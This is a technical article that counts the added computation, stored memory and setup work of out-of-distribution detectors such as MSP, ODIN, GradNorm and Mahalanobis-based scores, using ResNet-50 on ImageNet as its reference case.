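# The computational cost of out-of-distribution detectors: scoring time, stored state and setup

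## What an OOD detector does and which costs to count

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier of animal photographs assigns an animal class to any image, even a photograph of a car, because its output layer has no other classes. An OOD detector runs alongside the model and scores how much each input differs from the training data. The operator can use the score to decide whether to reject the model's prediction or send the image to a person.

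Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and all others are OOD. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that the definition of "distribution" depends on the application, and that most research defines it by class, so that an OOD image shows something outside the model's label set. By this definition, a blurred photograph of a dog is still ID for a model with a dog class. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 methods, formally defines one distribution as OOD relative to another if almost all of its probability mass lies in regions where the other has almost none. Benchmarks use a cruder rule, taking their OOD images from public datasets whose classes do not overlap with the model's.

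*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the name "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Their detector used only the largest class probability, which the model computes anyway, so it added almost no computation. Some later detectors compute gradients, invert large matrices or search through the features of every training image. *CORE* (2026) describes a detector that adds two dot products and a little arithmetic per input, and contrasts it with a competitor that needs a search index of about 10 GB. Zhang and colleagues' main results report only accuracy, so readers have to work out for themselves what computing resources each method needs.

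### Score, threshold and decision

A detector has a scoring function S and a threshold λ. Zhang and colleagues classify an input x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and as ID otherwise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the opposite sign, so high scores mean ID. The choice of sign doesn't affect cost. Below, a larger score means stronger evidence that an input is OOD.

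The threshold λ can come from ID data alone, which matters because nobody can collect in advance the unknown inputs that a deployed model will meet. Sun and colleagues choose λ so that the detector accepts a high share of ID inputs, typically 95%. To do this, one scores a set of ID images not used in training, sorts the scores and sets λ at the 95th percentile. Zhang and colleagues reserve 5,000 ImageNet images for validation; with a set of that size, the detector would reject 250 images.

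The acceptance rate on fresh ID data has a standard error of roughly √(0.95 × 0.05 / n) for n validation images. This is 0.3 percentage points for 5,000 images and 2.2 points for 100.

### Where a detector attaches to the model

The layers of a classifier before the final one turn an image into a feature, a vector of d numbers. The final layer multiplies this vector by a matrix with one row for each of the C classes and adds a constant per class, which gives C raw class scores called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. One run of the network on an input is called a forward pass.

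The detectors that need the least computation reduce the C logits or probabilities to one number. Others compare the feature with statistics of the training features, such as class means and a covariance matrix. Nearest-neighbour detectors keep the training features themselves in a feature bank and score an input by the distance from its feature to the k-th nearest stored vector. Other detectors do further computation in the network, either running it again on altered copies of the input or computing gradients, the derivatives of an output with respect to the input or an inner layer.

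A detector can attach to a model in several places, and then its costs add up. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines a score from the logits, gradients at a late layer, and a comparison of the model's predictions on each original image, its mirror image and a crop.

Where a detector attaches to the network gives a fair first guess at what setup it needs. *Detectors*, the overview page of the pytorch-ood software library, lists 35 detectors with the input each one takes and whether it needs fitting to ID data. Only 3 of the 9 detectors that take logits need fitting, compared with 11 of the 13 that take features.

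### Setup, threshold setting and scoring

Most of these detectors are post-hoc, meaning they leave the trained model unchanged. Others change the training, for example by adding outlier images. The time and memory a detector adds are easiest to compare among post-hoc detectors, because the model itself uses the same amount of each for all of them.

The first stage of a post-hoc detector is setup. Depending on the method, this means running the training set through the model to extract features, fitting statistics, building a search index or tuning free parameters. Setting the threshold then takes one scoring run over the ID validation images. After that, the detector scores every input for as long as the system runs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) similarly separates post-hoc methods that act at calibration time from those that act at inference time. The stages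 are not always distinct. A simple logit detector needs no setup before the threshold is set, and some online detectors update their stored state with every batch they score.

Setup time and scoring time need separate figures, because a method can shorten one without shortening the other. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) describes a way to build an ensemble, a group of networks whose outputs are combined, from a single trained network. Training that network on the small image dataset CIFAR-10 took 8,010 seconds, and building 50 variants of it took at most about 100 seconds more. Training 50 separate networks for an ensemble would take about 111 hours. The two ensembles take almost the same time to run, 7.53 and 7.26 milliseconds per image, because each needs 50 forward passes.

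### The costs to count

*Scoring cost* is the work that a detector adds for each input after the model's ordinary forward pass. One can count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs) from the detector's formula, without running it. Much of the work consists of multiply-adds, each of which counts as two FLOPs (one multiplication and one addition). The dot product of two vectors of length d therefore takes about 2d FLOPs.

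A detector's relative overhead is its FLOPs divided by those of the model's forward pass, so it depends on the model as much as on the detector. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) found that many scores add negligible overhead, but that nearest-neighbour methods add significant overhead when the model is small and its forward pass is fast.

*Stored state* is everything a detector keeps in memory beyond the model's own weights. Its size is the number of stored values times the bytes per value (4 for a 32-bit float, 2 for a 16-bit one). Scoring also needs temporary working memory, so *Perturb and Correct* separately reports the memory a method occupies permanently on the graphics processor and its peak memory during use.

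*Setup* is the one-time work needed before a detector can score its first input. It can be zero, but a detector that needs the feature of every ImageNet training image requires about 1.28 million forward passes, about 256 times as many as setting a threshold on 5,000 images.

*Access to training data* is a requirement that can rule a detector out, however little computation or memory it uses. Someone who downloads a trained model may not have the images it was trained on. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares 20 detectors on ImageNet, 11 of which need statistics or features from the training set. It also matters whether the training data can be deleted after setup or whether the deployed system keeps something derived from individual examples. Zhang and colleagues warn that detectors that rely on representations of training samples are vulnerable to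 privacy attacks. Even a detector that needs nothing from the training set requires some ID data to set its threshold. Gursoy and Mansard's method uses only ID validation images for all of its calibration.

A FLOP count does not give running time, which can be reported as latency, the time until one input's score is ready, or as throughput, the number of inputs scored per second. Scoring inputs together in a batch usually makes better use of the hardware and raises throughput, but each input then waits for the whole batch. The 7.53 milliseconds per image in *Perturb and Correct* come from batches of 256 and correspond to a throughput of about 133 images per second. A full batch takes about 1.9 seconds, so a user would wait nearly that long for the score of any one image in it.

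### FPR95 and AUROC

A cost means little without the accuracy that it buys. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a score ranks inputs across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. The formula in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives half credit for ties:

AUROC = Pr(S_OOD > S_ID) + ½ Pr(S_OOD = S_ID)

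Random guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%.

FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures a detector's performance at a single threshold. Sun and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and report the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 the same way. Lower values are better, and a detector that guesses at random scores 95%.

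Some papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of anomalous inputs, and reports the share of clean inputs that it flags. The two quantities can differ widely. If 90 of 100 OOD images score above all 100 ID images and the other 10 score below them all, a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images also accepts 10 OOD images, so FPR95 is 10%. To catch 95 of the OOD images, the threshold has to drop below every ID score, so FPR95 is 100% under the benchmark's definition. AUROC is 90% in both cases. From here on, FPR95 means the share of OOD inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. This definition is closer to practice, because an operator can set that threshold without any OOD data.

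### A reference configuration

The formulas give concrete figures once N (the number of stored training examples), d and C have values. ResNet-50, a convolutional network for images, and ImageNet-1k, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, make a convenient reference case because Sun et al., Zhang et al. and Lee et al. all report results for the pair, although ResNet-50 is small and old by the standards of 2026.

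| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Training images, N | 1,281,167 |
| Feature length, d | 2,048 |
| Classes, C | 1,000 |
| One forward pass | about 8.2 GFLOPs (billion FLOPs) |
| Model weights | about 25.6 million, or 102 MB as 32-bit floats |

Published FLOP counts for the forward pass differ by a factor of two because PyTorch counts a multiply-add as one operation and OpenVINO counts it as two. PyTorch's *resnet50* page lists 4.09 GFLOPs, while OpenVINO's *resnet-50-pytorch* page lists 8.216 for the same architecture. Dividing a detector's FLOPs by PyTorch's figure without adjusting for this doubles the apparent overhead. File sizes also differ slightly, since PyTorch's 97.8 MB uses megabytes of 2²⁰ bytes and the 102 MB above uses megabytes of one million bytes.

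The final layer of ResNet-50 multiplies a 2,048-dimensional feature vector by a 1,000-row matrix. This takes about 2 million multiply-adds, or 4.1 million FLOPs, which is 0.05% of the forward pass. A detector that does a similar amount of arithmetic adds almost nothing to the FLOP count.

Lee and colleagues, who developed the DART detector, provide a table for checking such counts. It lists the added arithmetic and stored state of nine detectors on ImageNet with ResNet-50. The arithmetic is given in GFLOPs per batch and as a percentage of one forward pass, and the state as a number of 32-bit values and in megabytes. Each test batch holds 200 images, 100 ID and 100 OOD, so the batch figures must be divided by 200 to get per-image figures. The two arithmetic columns together imply about 1,636 GFLOPs for a batch's forward pass, or 8.18 per image, so the table counts each multiply-add as two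 FLOPs.

The paper's measured running times come from a different network, RegNetY-16GF, and cover only the scoring after the forward pass, so they are not comparable with these rows. The arithmetic and the state should follow from a detector's formula and the values of N, d and C. The counts in later sections must therefore match the table's rows, or any difference must be explained.

### The cost sheet

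The sheet below covers one detector. The detector's formula determines the number of operations and bytes, while the other entries depend on how the detector obtains its statistics or stored features.

| Entry | What to write down | This detector |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per input | FLOPs added after the forward pass, including any extra passes; also as a share of 8.2 GFLOPs | |
| Bytes stored | Number of stored values × bytes per value | |
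| Setup work | Forward passes over training data, fitting, index building, tuning, threshold setting | |
| Training data needed | None, during setup only, or kept in the deployed system | |

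## Counting the cost of scores from logits and from extra passes

A classifier's forward pass ends with C logits, so a detector that uses only these adds very little work. Below, f_c is the logit of class c and p_c is its softmax probability. The table gives four widely used scores of this kind, with signs chosen so that a larger score is stronger evidence that the input is OOD. Each comparison, addition, exponential or power counts as one operation.

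| Score | Formula | Operations per input | At C = 1,000 | Stored values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | −max p_c | 4C | 4,000 | none |
| Maximum logit | −max f_c | C | 1,000 | none |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(f_c) | 4C | 4,000 | none |
| Generalized entropy (GEN) | Σ p_c^γ (1 − p_c)^γ | 9C | 9,000 | two settings |

MSP, the score from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, can be computed without all C probabilities, because the largest one equals 1 / Σ exp(f_c − f_max), where f_max is the largest logit. The detector compares the logits to find f_max, subtracts it from each logit, exponentiates the results and adds them. This takes four operations per class, plus one division at the end. Lee and colleagues' table lists MSP at 0.0006 GFLOPs per batch of 200 images, or 3,000 FLOPs per image. That is three FLOPs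 per class, which matches the count here if comparisons are excluded.

Even 4,000 operations are only 0.00005% of ResNet-50's forward pass. An exponential takes longer than an addition on most hardware, but counting each exponential as 20 operations would raise the total to only 23,000.

The maximum logit skips the softmax altogether. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed it for problems with hundreds of classes. The energy score replaces the maximum with a smooth version of it, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) derives the relation between the three scores. With E for the energy,

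log(max p_c) = f_max + E

In the paper's example, an ID image and a photograph of a house number have almost the same softmax confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The difference doesn't show in the softmax confidence because softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. Because the three scores are related, a system that computes MSP can also report the maximum logit and the energy with a couple of extra operations.

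*GEN* (Liu, Lochman and Zach, 2023) scores an input by the shape of its whole probability vector. The score uses an exponent γ between 0 and 1, which defaults to 0.1 in PyTorch-OOD (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gen*). With an exponent this small, even tiny probabilities contribute heavily to the score. A class with a probability of one in a million adds 0.25, while no class can add more than 0.87. Nine hundred such classes would together hold less than 0.1% of the probability but add 226. Liu and colleagues therefore sum over only the M largest probabilities.

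This truncation makes the score more robust but adds more computation than it saves, because sorting 1,000 probabilities takes about 10,000 comparisons. The PyTorch-OOD version leaves out the truncation and sums over all classes.

Other entropies take about the same amount of computation. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists several, including the Shannon entropy, −Σ p_c log p_c, and the collision entropy, −log Σ p_c². At this scale, the code affects running time more than the operation count does. Gursoy and Mansard found that GEN took about three times as long as energy in total, and they attribute its slowness to per-batch overhead in the implementation.

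The four scores differ in the access they need. MSP and GEN work with a model that returns only probabilities, the black-box case Liu and colleagues had in mind. The maximum logit and the energy need the logits. Adding the same constant to every logit changes both of these scores but leaves the softmax unchanged, so neither can be recovered from the probabilities.

### Activation shaping: repeating the final layer

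ReAct, ASH and SCALE change the feature vector z, run the final layer again on the result and compute a logit score, usually the energy, from the new logits. With z_i for the i-th of the d features, the changes are:

- **ReAct:** replace z_i with min(z_i, b), where b is a fixed cap.
- **ASH:** set every feature below the input's own p-th percentile to zero and multiply the rest by exp(Q / Q_p).
- **SCALE:** multiply every feature by exp(Q / Q_p) and remove none.

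Q is the sum of all the input's features, and Q_p is the sum of those above the percentile. The ASH formula is for the variant that rescales the surviving features. Of the two simpler variants, one leaves those features unchanged and the other sets them all to the same value.

ReAct's cap takes 2,048 comparisons in the reference configuration, and finding a percentile by sorting 2,048 values takes about 22,500 comparisons. Both take much less computation than the second run of the final layer, which repeats its C × d = 2.05 million multiply-adds (4.1 million FLOPs, or 0.05% of the forward pass). The final layer has to run twice because the operator normally wants the class prediction from the original logits.

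SCALE can avoid the second run because it multiplies the whole feature vector by one number, s, so the new logits can be computed from the old ones. If a_c is the constant that the final layer adds for class c, the new logit is s(f_c − a_c) + a_c. This takes about 3,000 operations instead of 4.1 million. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) scales the logits directly and needs no training data. ASH has no such shortcut, but at p = 90 it keeps only about 205 features, so software that skips the zeros would do a tenth of the multiplications.

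Only ReAct needs a value fitted on ID data. It stores one number, the cap b, which is typically a high percentile of the features over many ID images. ASH and SCALE compute their percentiles separately for each input, so they store only the setting p, which the user chooses in advance.

Sources disagree about which ID data ReAct requires. Liu et al. and Lee et al. class it with the methods that depend on the training set, while Gursoy and Mansard fit it on ID validation images. Since b is a single percentile, a few thousand ID images should be enough to estimate it, so someone without the training set can still use ReAct.

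### ODIN: a backward pass and a second forward pass

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, which alters the image itself. ODIN relies on the observation that small pixel changes favouring the predicted class tend to raise the model's confidence more for ID images than for OOD images. The procedure has four steps.

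1. Run the network on the image x, divide the logits by a temperature T, apply the softmax and note the predicted class ŷ.
2. Run backpropagation from log p_ŷ all the way to the pixels, which gives the gradient of the log-probability with respect to each pixel value.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount ε in the direction that raises p_ŷ: x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log p_ŷ).
4. Run the network on x̃, divide the logits by T again and take −max p_c as the OOD score.

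The first step uses the model's ordinary forward pass, which also supplies the class prediction. The method therefore adds one backward pass, one more forward pass and a negligible amount of arithmetic on the pixels.

Lee and colleagues list ODIN at 4,907.02 GFLOPs per batch, or 24.5 GFLOPs per image, which is 300% of a forward pass. They describe the added work as one forward pass and one full backward pass, so the backward pass must account for 200%. The usual way of counting operations explains this figure. In the forward direction, a layer multiplies its input x by its weights W. In the backward direction, it receives the gradient g of its output and computes both Wᵀg, which it passes to the layer below, and gxᵀ, the gradient of its own weights. Each of these two products takes about as many multiply-adds as the forward product, and the same holds for convolutions.

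The 300% figure assumes a full backward pass, but ODIN never uses the weight gradients. Switching them off roughly halves the backward pass and reduces the added work to about 200%, or 16.4 GFLOPs per image. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) reports a measured latency for ODIN of about 2.5 times that of MSP on a small network, which is closer to the lower count.

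Lee and colleagues list ODIN's stored state as two numbers, T and ε, which take up 8 bytes in all. Finding them takes far more work than storing them. Liang and colleagues chose T from 10 values and ε from 21, using 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. For each image, searching the whole grid takes one ordinary forward pass, ten backward passes (because T changes the gradient) and 200 forward passes on altered copies (ε = 0 needs none). Even if a backward pass takes only as much work as a forward pass, the search takes as much work as 211 forward passes per image, or 211,000 for 1,000 images.

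The search also needs OOD images, which an operator may not have. Liang and colleagues report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems unimportant. If so, the operator could use any convenient set. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) criticizes the original method for using a separate ε for each OOD dataset in the benchmark, and changes the search to use no OOD data.

### GradNorm: a gradient without a backward pass

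GradNorm, from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021), also uses a gradient, but with respect to the model's weights. It takes the gradient of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution over classes and the model's softmax output, which measures how far the prediction is from giving every class the same probability. It then adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The sum tends to be larger for ID inputs, so its negative serves as the OOD score.

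If the gradient covered all the weights, every input would need a full backward pass. Huang and colleagues use only the weights of the final layer, which was also the most accurate choice in their tests. For that layer the gradient has a simple form. At a temperature of 1, the derivative of the divergence with respect to logit f_c is p_c − 1/C. The weight W_ci multiplies feature z_i on the way to logit f_c, so its derivative is z_i (p_c − 1/C). The sum of absolute values over all C × d weights then splits into two factors:

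Σ_c Σ_i |z_i (p_c − 1/C)| = (Σ_i |z_i|) × (Σ_c |p_c − 1/C|)

The first factor depends only on the feature and the second only on the probabilities. The forward pass has already produced the feature and the logits, so only the softmax and the two sums remain to be computed, which takes about 8C + 2d operations, or 12,000 in the reference configuration. GradNorm therefore takes about as much computation as GEN and stores nothing.

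An implementation that follows GradNorm's definition literally does much more computation. It builds a gradient of 2.05 million values for every image, which takes 8.2 MB in 32-bit floats. The score needs each image's gradient separately, but automatic differentiation software normally sums the weight gradients over a batch. Simple code therefore processes the images one at a time and loses the benefit of batching. A slow measured time for GradNorm may be due to the implementation rather than the score itself.

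### TriScore: three views of each image

TriScore, the combined detector by Gursoy and Mansard, makes one forward pass on each of three views: the original image, its mirror image and a central crop at 90% scale, enlarged to the original size. It then computes three scores.

The energy score is computed from the original image's logits after subtracting the mean logit vector of the ID validation images. The boundary score measures how easily a change in the features could alter the prediction. For each view, the detector takes the margin Δ between the largest logit and the average of the next four, then computes the gradient g of that margin with respect to a late layer's output. The ratio Δ² / ‖g‖² approximates the squared distance the features would have to move to bring the margin to zero. The boundary score is the negative logarithm of this ratio, averaged over the three views. The consistency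 score is the average difference between the prediction on the original image and the predictions on the other two views, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two distributions.

The detector standardises each of the three scores with its mean and standard deviation on ID data, then takes their weighted sum. A score that exceeds a high quantile of its ID values gets more weight for that input.

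Gursoy and Mansard count three forward passes and three backward passes that stop at the late layer. One forward pass is the model's ordinary one, so the other two add 16.4 GFLOPs, or 200%. The backward passes add almost no computation because, in ResNet-50, only average pooling and the final layer lie between the chosen layer and the logits, and both are linear. Apart from a constant factor due to the pooling, the gradient of the margin is the top class's row of final-layer weights minus the average of the rows for the next four classes. A few additions on five rows of 2,048 numbers can therefore replace each backward pass.

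For uses where latency is critical, Gursoy and Mansard suggest the energy score alone or the energy and boundary scores together. The second option saves little time because their boundary score averages over all three views, so dropping the consistency score removes no forward passes. A larger saving would require computing the boundary score on the original image only.

TriScore stores the 1,000 mean logits and 11 fitted numbers, about 4 KB.

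### Small stored state, high latency

ODIN stores 8 bytes and ReAct stores 4, but ODIN adds about 4,000 to 6,000 times as much arithmetic as ReAct. Latency also depends on whether the passes can run at the same time. ODIN has to run a forward pass, a backward pass and a second forward pass one after another. TriScore's three forward passes are independent, so they can run together as a batch. On a graphics processor with spare capacity, the batch can take less than three times as long as one pass. Under full load this advantage disappears, because the processor still has to do the arithmetic for all three passes.

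A backward pass also needs working memory that the stored-state figure doesn't include. During ordinary inference, the software can discard each layer's output once no later layer needs it. Backpropagation uses these outputs, called activations, in reverse order, so the software normally keeps them until the backward pass reaches their layer. The convolutions in ResNet-50 produce about 11.1 million values for a 224 × 224 image, or 44 MB in 32-bit floats. A batch of 200 needs 8.9 GB for these values alone, nearly 90 times the size of the model's weights. ODIN could use less memory, because it doesn't need weight gradients and so mainly needs a record of which activations were positive, but standard software often keeps the full values.

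Some deployed systems can't run a backward pass, because inference-only software executes a fixed graph of forward operations and many such runtimes can't compute gradients. This rules out ODIN unless someone writes its backward pass as forward operations for every layer. GradNorm and TriScore's boundary score need gradients only near the output, where the formulas above reduce them to arithmetic on the features, logits and final-layer weights. A developer can add that arithmetic to the model's graph before exporting it.

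## Counting the cost of detectors that store fitted statistics

ResNet-50 reduces a feature of 2,048 numbers to 1,000 logits, so a detector that uses only the logits misses some of the information in the feature. The Mahalanobis, ViM, fDBD and ClaFR detectors compare the feature itself with a summary of fixed size, such as class means, a covariance matrix or the axes of a subspace. The size of the summary depends on the feature dimension d and the number of classes C, but not on the number of training examples N, so a training set ten times as large would not change the size of the stored state or the scoring time.

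The table gives the counts for the reference configuration.

| Detector | Stored values | Memory | FLOPs per input | Share of a forward pass | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, class by class | 6,242,304 | 25.0 MB | 8.4 billion | 102% | training features and labels |
| Mahalanobis, precomputed | 6,243,304 | 25.0 MB | 12.5 million | 0.15% | training features and labels |
| ViM | 2,148,353 | 8.6 MB | 4.3 million | 0.05% | training features, final-layer weights |
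| fDBD | 1,001,048 | 4.0 MB | 9,000 | 0.0001% | final-layer weights, mean training feature |
| ClaFR | at most 2,048,000 | at most 8.2 MB | at most 4.1 million | 0.05% | final-layer weights |

### The Mahalanobis detector

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature lies from a mean, relative to how widely the training features spread in each direction. If the standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 units from the mean adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second.

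*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) used this distance for OOD detection. Setup averages the training features of each class to get C class means μ_c. It then subtracts from every training feature the mean of its class and computes a single covariance matrix from all the differences. The inverse of that matrix is the precision matrix P, with d × d entries. The squared distance from an input's feature z to class c is

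M_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ P (z − μ_c)

and the OOD score is the smallest of the C distances. An input therefore scores high only if it is far from every class mean. The method amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution to each class, with the same covariance for all, and asking how plausible z is under the best-fitting one.

The means take Cd = 2,048,000 numbers and the precision matrix P takes d² = 4,194,304. The total is 6,242,304 numbers, or 25 MB, about a quarter of the size of ResNet-50's weights. Lee and colleagues list exactly this state for MDS++, a variant that differs only in normalising the features first. Because P is symmetric, storing only half of it would save 8.4 MB, but ordinary matrix routines expect the full matrix.

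The class in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis* stores both the covariance matrix and its inverse, although scoring uses only the inverse. Keeping both brings the total to 41.7 MB. The formula in the same file's documentation lacks a minus sign, so anyone who implements it as written will measure the distance to the farthest class instead of the nearest, which the code uses.

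### Removing the factor C

Code that follows the definition handles one class at a time. It subtracts μ_c from z, multiplies the difference by P, and takes the dot product of the result with the difference. This takes d² + d multiply-adds per class and C(d² + d) = 4.2 billion (8.4 GFLOPs) for all classes, so scoring an image takes slightly more arithmetic than classifying it.

Almost all of this work is repetition, because P multiplies 1,000 vectors that differ only in the mean subtracted from z. Multiplying out the brackets separates the parts that depend on the input from those that don't:

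M_c(z) = zᵀPz − 2zᵀ(Pμ_c) + μ_cᵀPμ_c

Setup can compute the C vectors Pμ_c and the C constants μ_cᵀPμ_c once. Three steps remain for each input.

1. Multiply z by P and take the dot product of the result with z, which takes d² + d multiply-adds. All classes share this term.
2. Take the dot product of z with each stored vector Pμ_c, which takes Cd multiply-adds.
3. Combine the three terms for each class and find the smallest total, which takes a few thousand operations.

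The total is 6.24 million multiply-adds, or 12.5 million FLOPs. This is 0.15% of a forward pass and about 1/670 of the class-by-class count. The vectors Pμ_c replace the means in memory, so the stored state grows only by the 1,000 constants, which take 4 KB.

The saving is a factor of about Cd / (C + d), which is always smaller than both C and d. With 10 classes and features of length 512, it is only about tenfold. Someone developing a detector on CIFAR-10 may not notice the waste, but it grows with the number of classes.

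The two calculations give the same result except for rounding. A 32-bit float holds about seven significant digits, and the three terms can be much larger than their total. If they are 1,000 times larger, only about four digits of the distance are accurate. Subtracting the overall mean of the training features from z and every μ_c beforehand leaves the distances unchanged and usually makes the terms smaller.

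Another way to remove the factor C avoids the problem. Setup computes the Cholesky factorisation of the precision matrix, P = LLᵀ, where L is triangular, and multiplies every class mean by Lᵀ. Scoring multiplies z by Lᵀ once and then computes ordinary squared distances to the transformed means. This subtracts before squaring, so large terms do not have to cancel. The `detectors` package passes a factor like L to its scoring function for each layer.

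### A cost that comes from the code

Lee and colleagues report that MDS++ takes 1,841.97 GFLOPs per batch of 200 images, or 112.61% of a forward pass. Class-by-class scoring accounts for about 1,679 GFLOPs, and the other 163 match the operation count of a common shortcut in matrix code.

If the rows of a matrix Z hold the B features of a batch, each with μ_c subtracted, the expression ZPZᵀ gives a B × B matrix. Its diagonal holds the B distances to class c. Every other entry combines two different images and has no use. Code that builds the whole matrix for every class and keeps only the diagonal takes

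2BCd² + 2B²Cd + BCd

With B = 200, the three terms are 1,677.72, 163.84 and 0.41 GFLOPs per batch. The total for this way of writing the calculation is 1,841.97 GFLOPs, which matches the published figure to the last digit. Precomputing the class terms would reduce this to 2.5 GFLOPs per batch, a factor of about 740, without changing the scores.

The middle term grows with the square of the batch size and comes to 2BCd per image. In a batch of 2,048 images, the unused products would take as much arithmetic as the multiplications by P. Larger batches normally raise throughput, but here they also increase the arithmetic per image.

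Code that computes unused products is common. An earlier version of the Mahalanobis class in pytorch-ood built the B × B matrix. The current version gets the distances by multiplying ZP by Z entry by entry and summing each row, but it still goes through the classes one at a time. In lm-polygraph, a library for language models, *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* computes a product for every pair of class means for each input and keeps only the diagonal. The extra work is small with a few means, but with 1,000 means of length 2,048 it would be about 2 billion multiply-adds per input.

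pytorch-ood also has a version that combines the Mahalanobis distance with ODIN's change to the image. It takes the gradient of the distance to the nearest class mean and adds the same backward pass and second forward pass as ODIN. The code also computes all the class distances twice, which in the reference configuration takes as much arithmetic as another two forward passes. Precomputation would reduce those two to 0.3% of one, but it can't remove the passes through the network.

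### Normalised features and the relative distance

MDS++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances. This takes about 3d = 6,000 operations per input and no extra memory. Mueller and Hein report consistent improvements across 44 ImageNet models in *Mahalanobis++* (2025). In Lee and colleagues' test on uncorrupted ImageNet images with RegNetY-16GF, normalisation lowered FPR95 from 79.2% to 41.9%. With a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, however, FPR95 rose from 80.0% to 86.0%, but AUROC improved from 70.0% to 75.5%.

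*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) addresses OOD inputs that closely resemble ID ones, on which the ordinary distance does poorly. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance M₀, measured from the mean μ₀ of all training features with the precision matrix P₀ of the whole set, ignoring class labels:

RMD_c(z) = M_c(z) − M₀(z)

The class in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.rmd* computes M₀ once per input and then loops over the classes. It stores both precision matrices and both covariance matrices, about 75 MB in all. Without the covariance matrices, the state would be 41.8 MB.

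Expanding the two distances together shows that one matrix is enough:

RMD_c(z) = zᵀ(P − P₀)z − 2zᵀ(Pμ_c − P₀μ₀) + a constant for each class

This has the same form as the expanded ordinary distance, so it takes the same arithmetic and the same 25 MB. When C is smaller than d, both can fall further. The covariance of the whole training set equals the shared within-class covariance plus the spread of the class means around μ₀. One thousand class means spread in at most 999 directions. With suitable axes, the components outside those directions contribute equally to M_c and M₀ and cancel. The detector can therefore project z onto 999 axes and compare the result with 1,000 short class vectors. This takes about 3 million multiply-adds and 12 MB, half of what the ordinary distance needs. Subtracting two nearly equal inverses can lose precision, so setup should use 64-bit floats.

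In Lee and colleagues' RegNetY-16GF test, the relative distance raised AUROC from 80.6% to 91.0%. Adding normalisation then lowered it to 89.7%, so the effects of the two changes are not additive.

### Longer features, more covariances and more layers

The precision matrix grows with the square of the feature length. The table shows the effect for 1,000 classes. Its first three feature lengths are those of ResNet-34, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50.

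| Feature length, d | Stored state | Class by class | Precomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.1 MB | 0.5 GFLOPs | 1.5 MFLOPs |
| 1,280 | 11.7 MB | 3.3 GFLOPs | 5.8 MFLOPs |
| 2,048 | 25.0 MB | 8.4 GFLOPs | 12.5 MFLOPs |
| 4,096 | 83.5 MB | 33.6 GFLOPs | 41.8 MFLOPs |

Storing the precision matrix in 16-bit floats would halve its size, but the matrix is poorly suited to rounding. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) notes that the covariance matrices of network features are often ill-conditioned, meaning that the features vary far more in some directions than in others. Inverting such a matrix gives the most weight to the directions with the least variation, so small errors in those directions can change the score a lot. pytorch-ood adds 0.000001 to each diagonal entry of the covariance matrix before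 inverting it.

**A covariance matrix for each class.** Sharing one matrix means assuming that every class spreads in the same way. The Gaussian-mixture detector in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.gmm* drops this assumption by fitting one matrix per class. The state then grows to Cd² = 4.2 billion numbers, or 16.8 GB, which is 1.6 times as many numbers as the features of the whole training set contain. Scoring again takes about 8.4 GFLOPs per input, but this time the method itself requires this computation, because the first term of the expanded distance contains a different matrix for each class and the classes no longer share a product with z.

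ImageNet also has too few images for these matrices, with about 1,281 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,281 feature vectors has a rank of at most 1,280, so the 2,048 × 2,048 matrix has no inverse unless the detector adds positive values to its diagonal. Storing only the variance of each feature per class avoids both problems but ignores correlations between features. This takes 4.1 million numbers, including the means.

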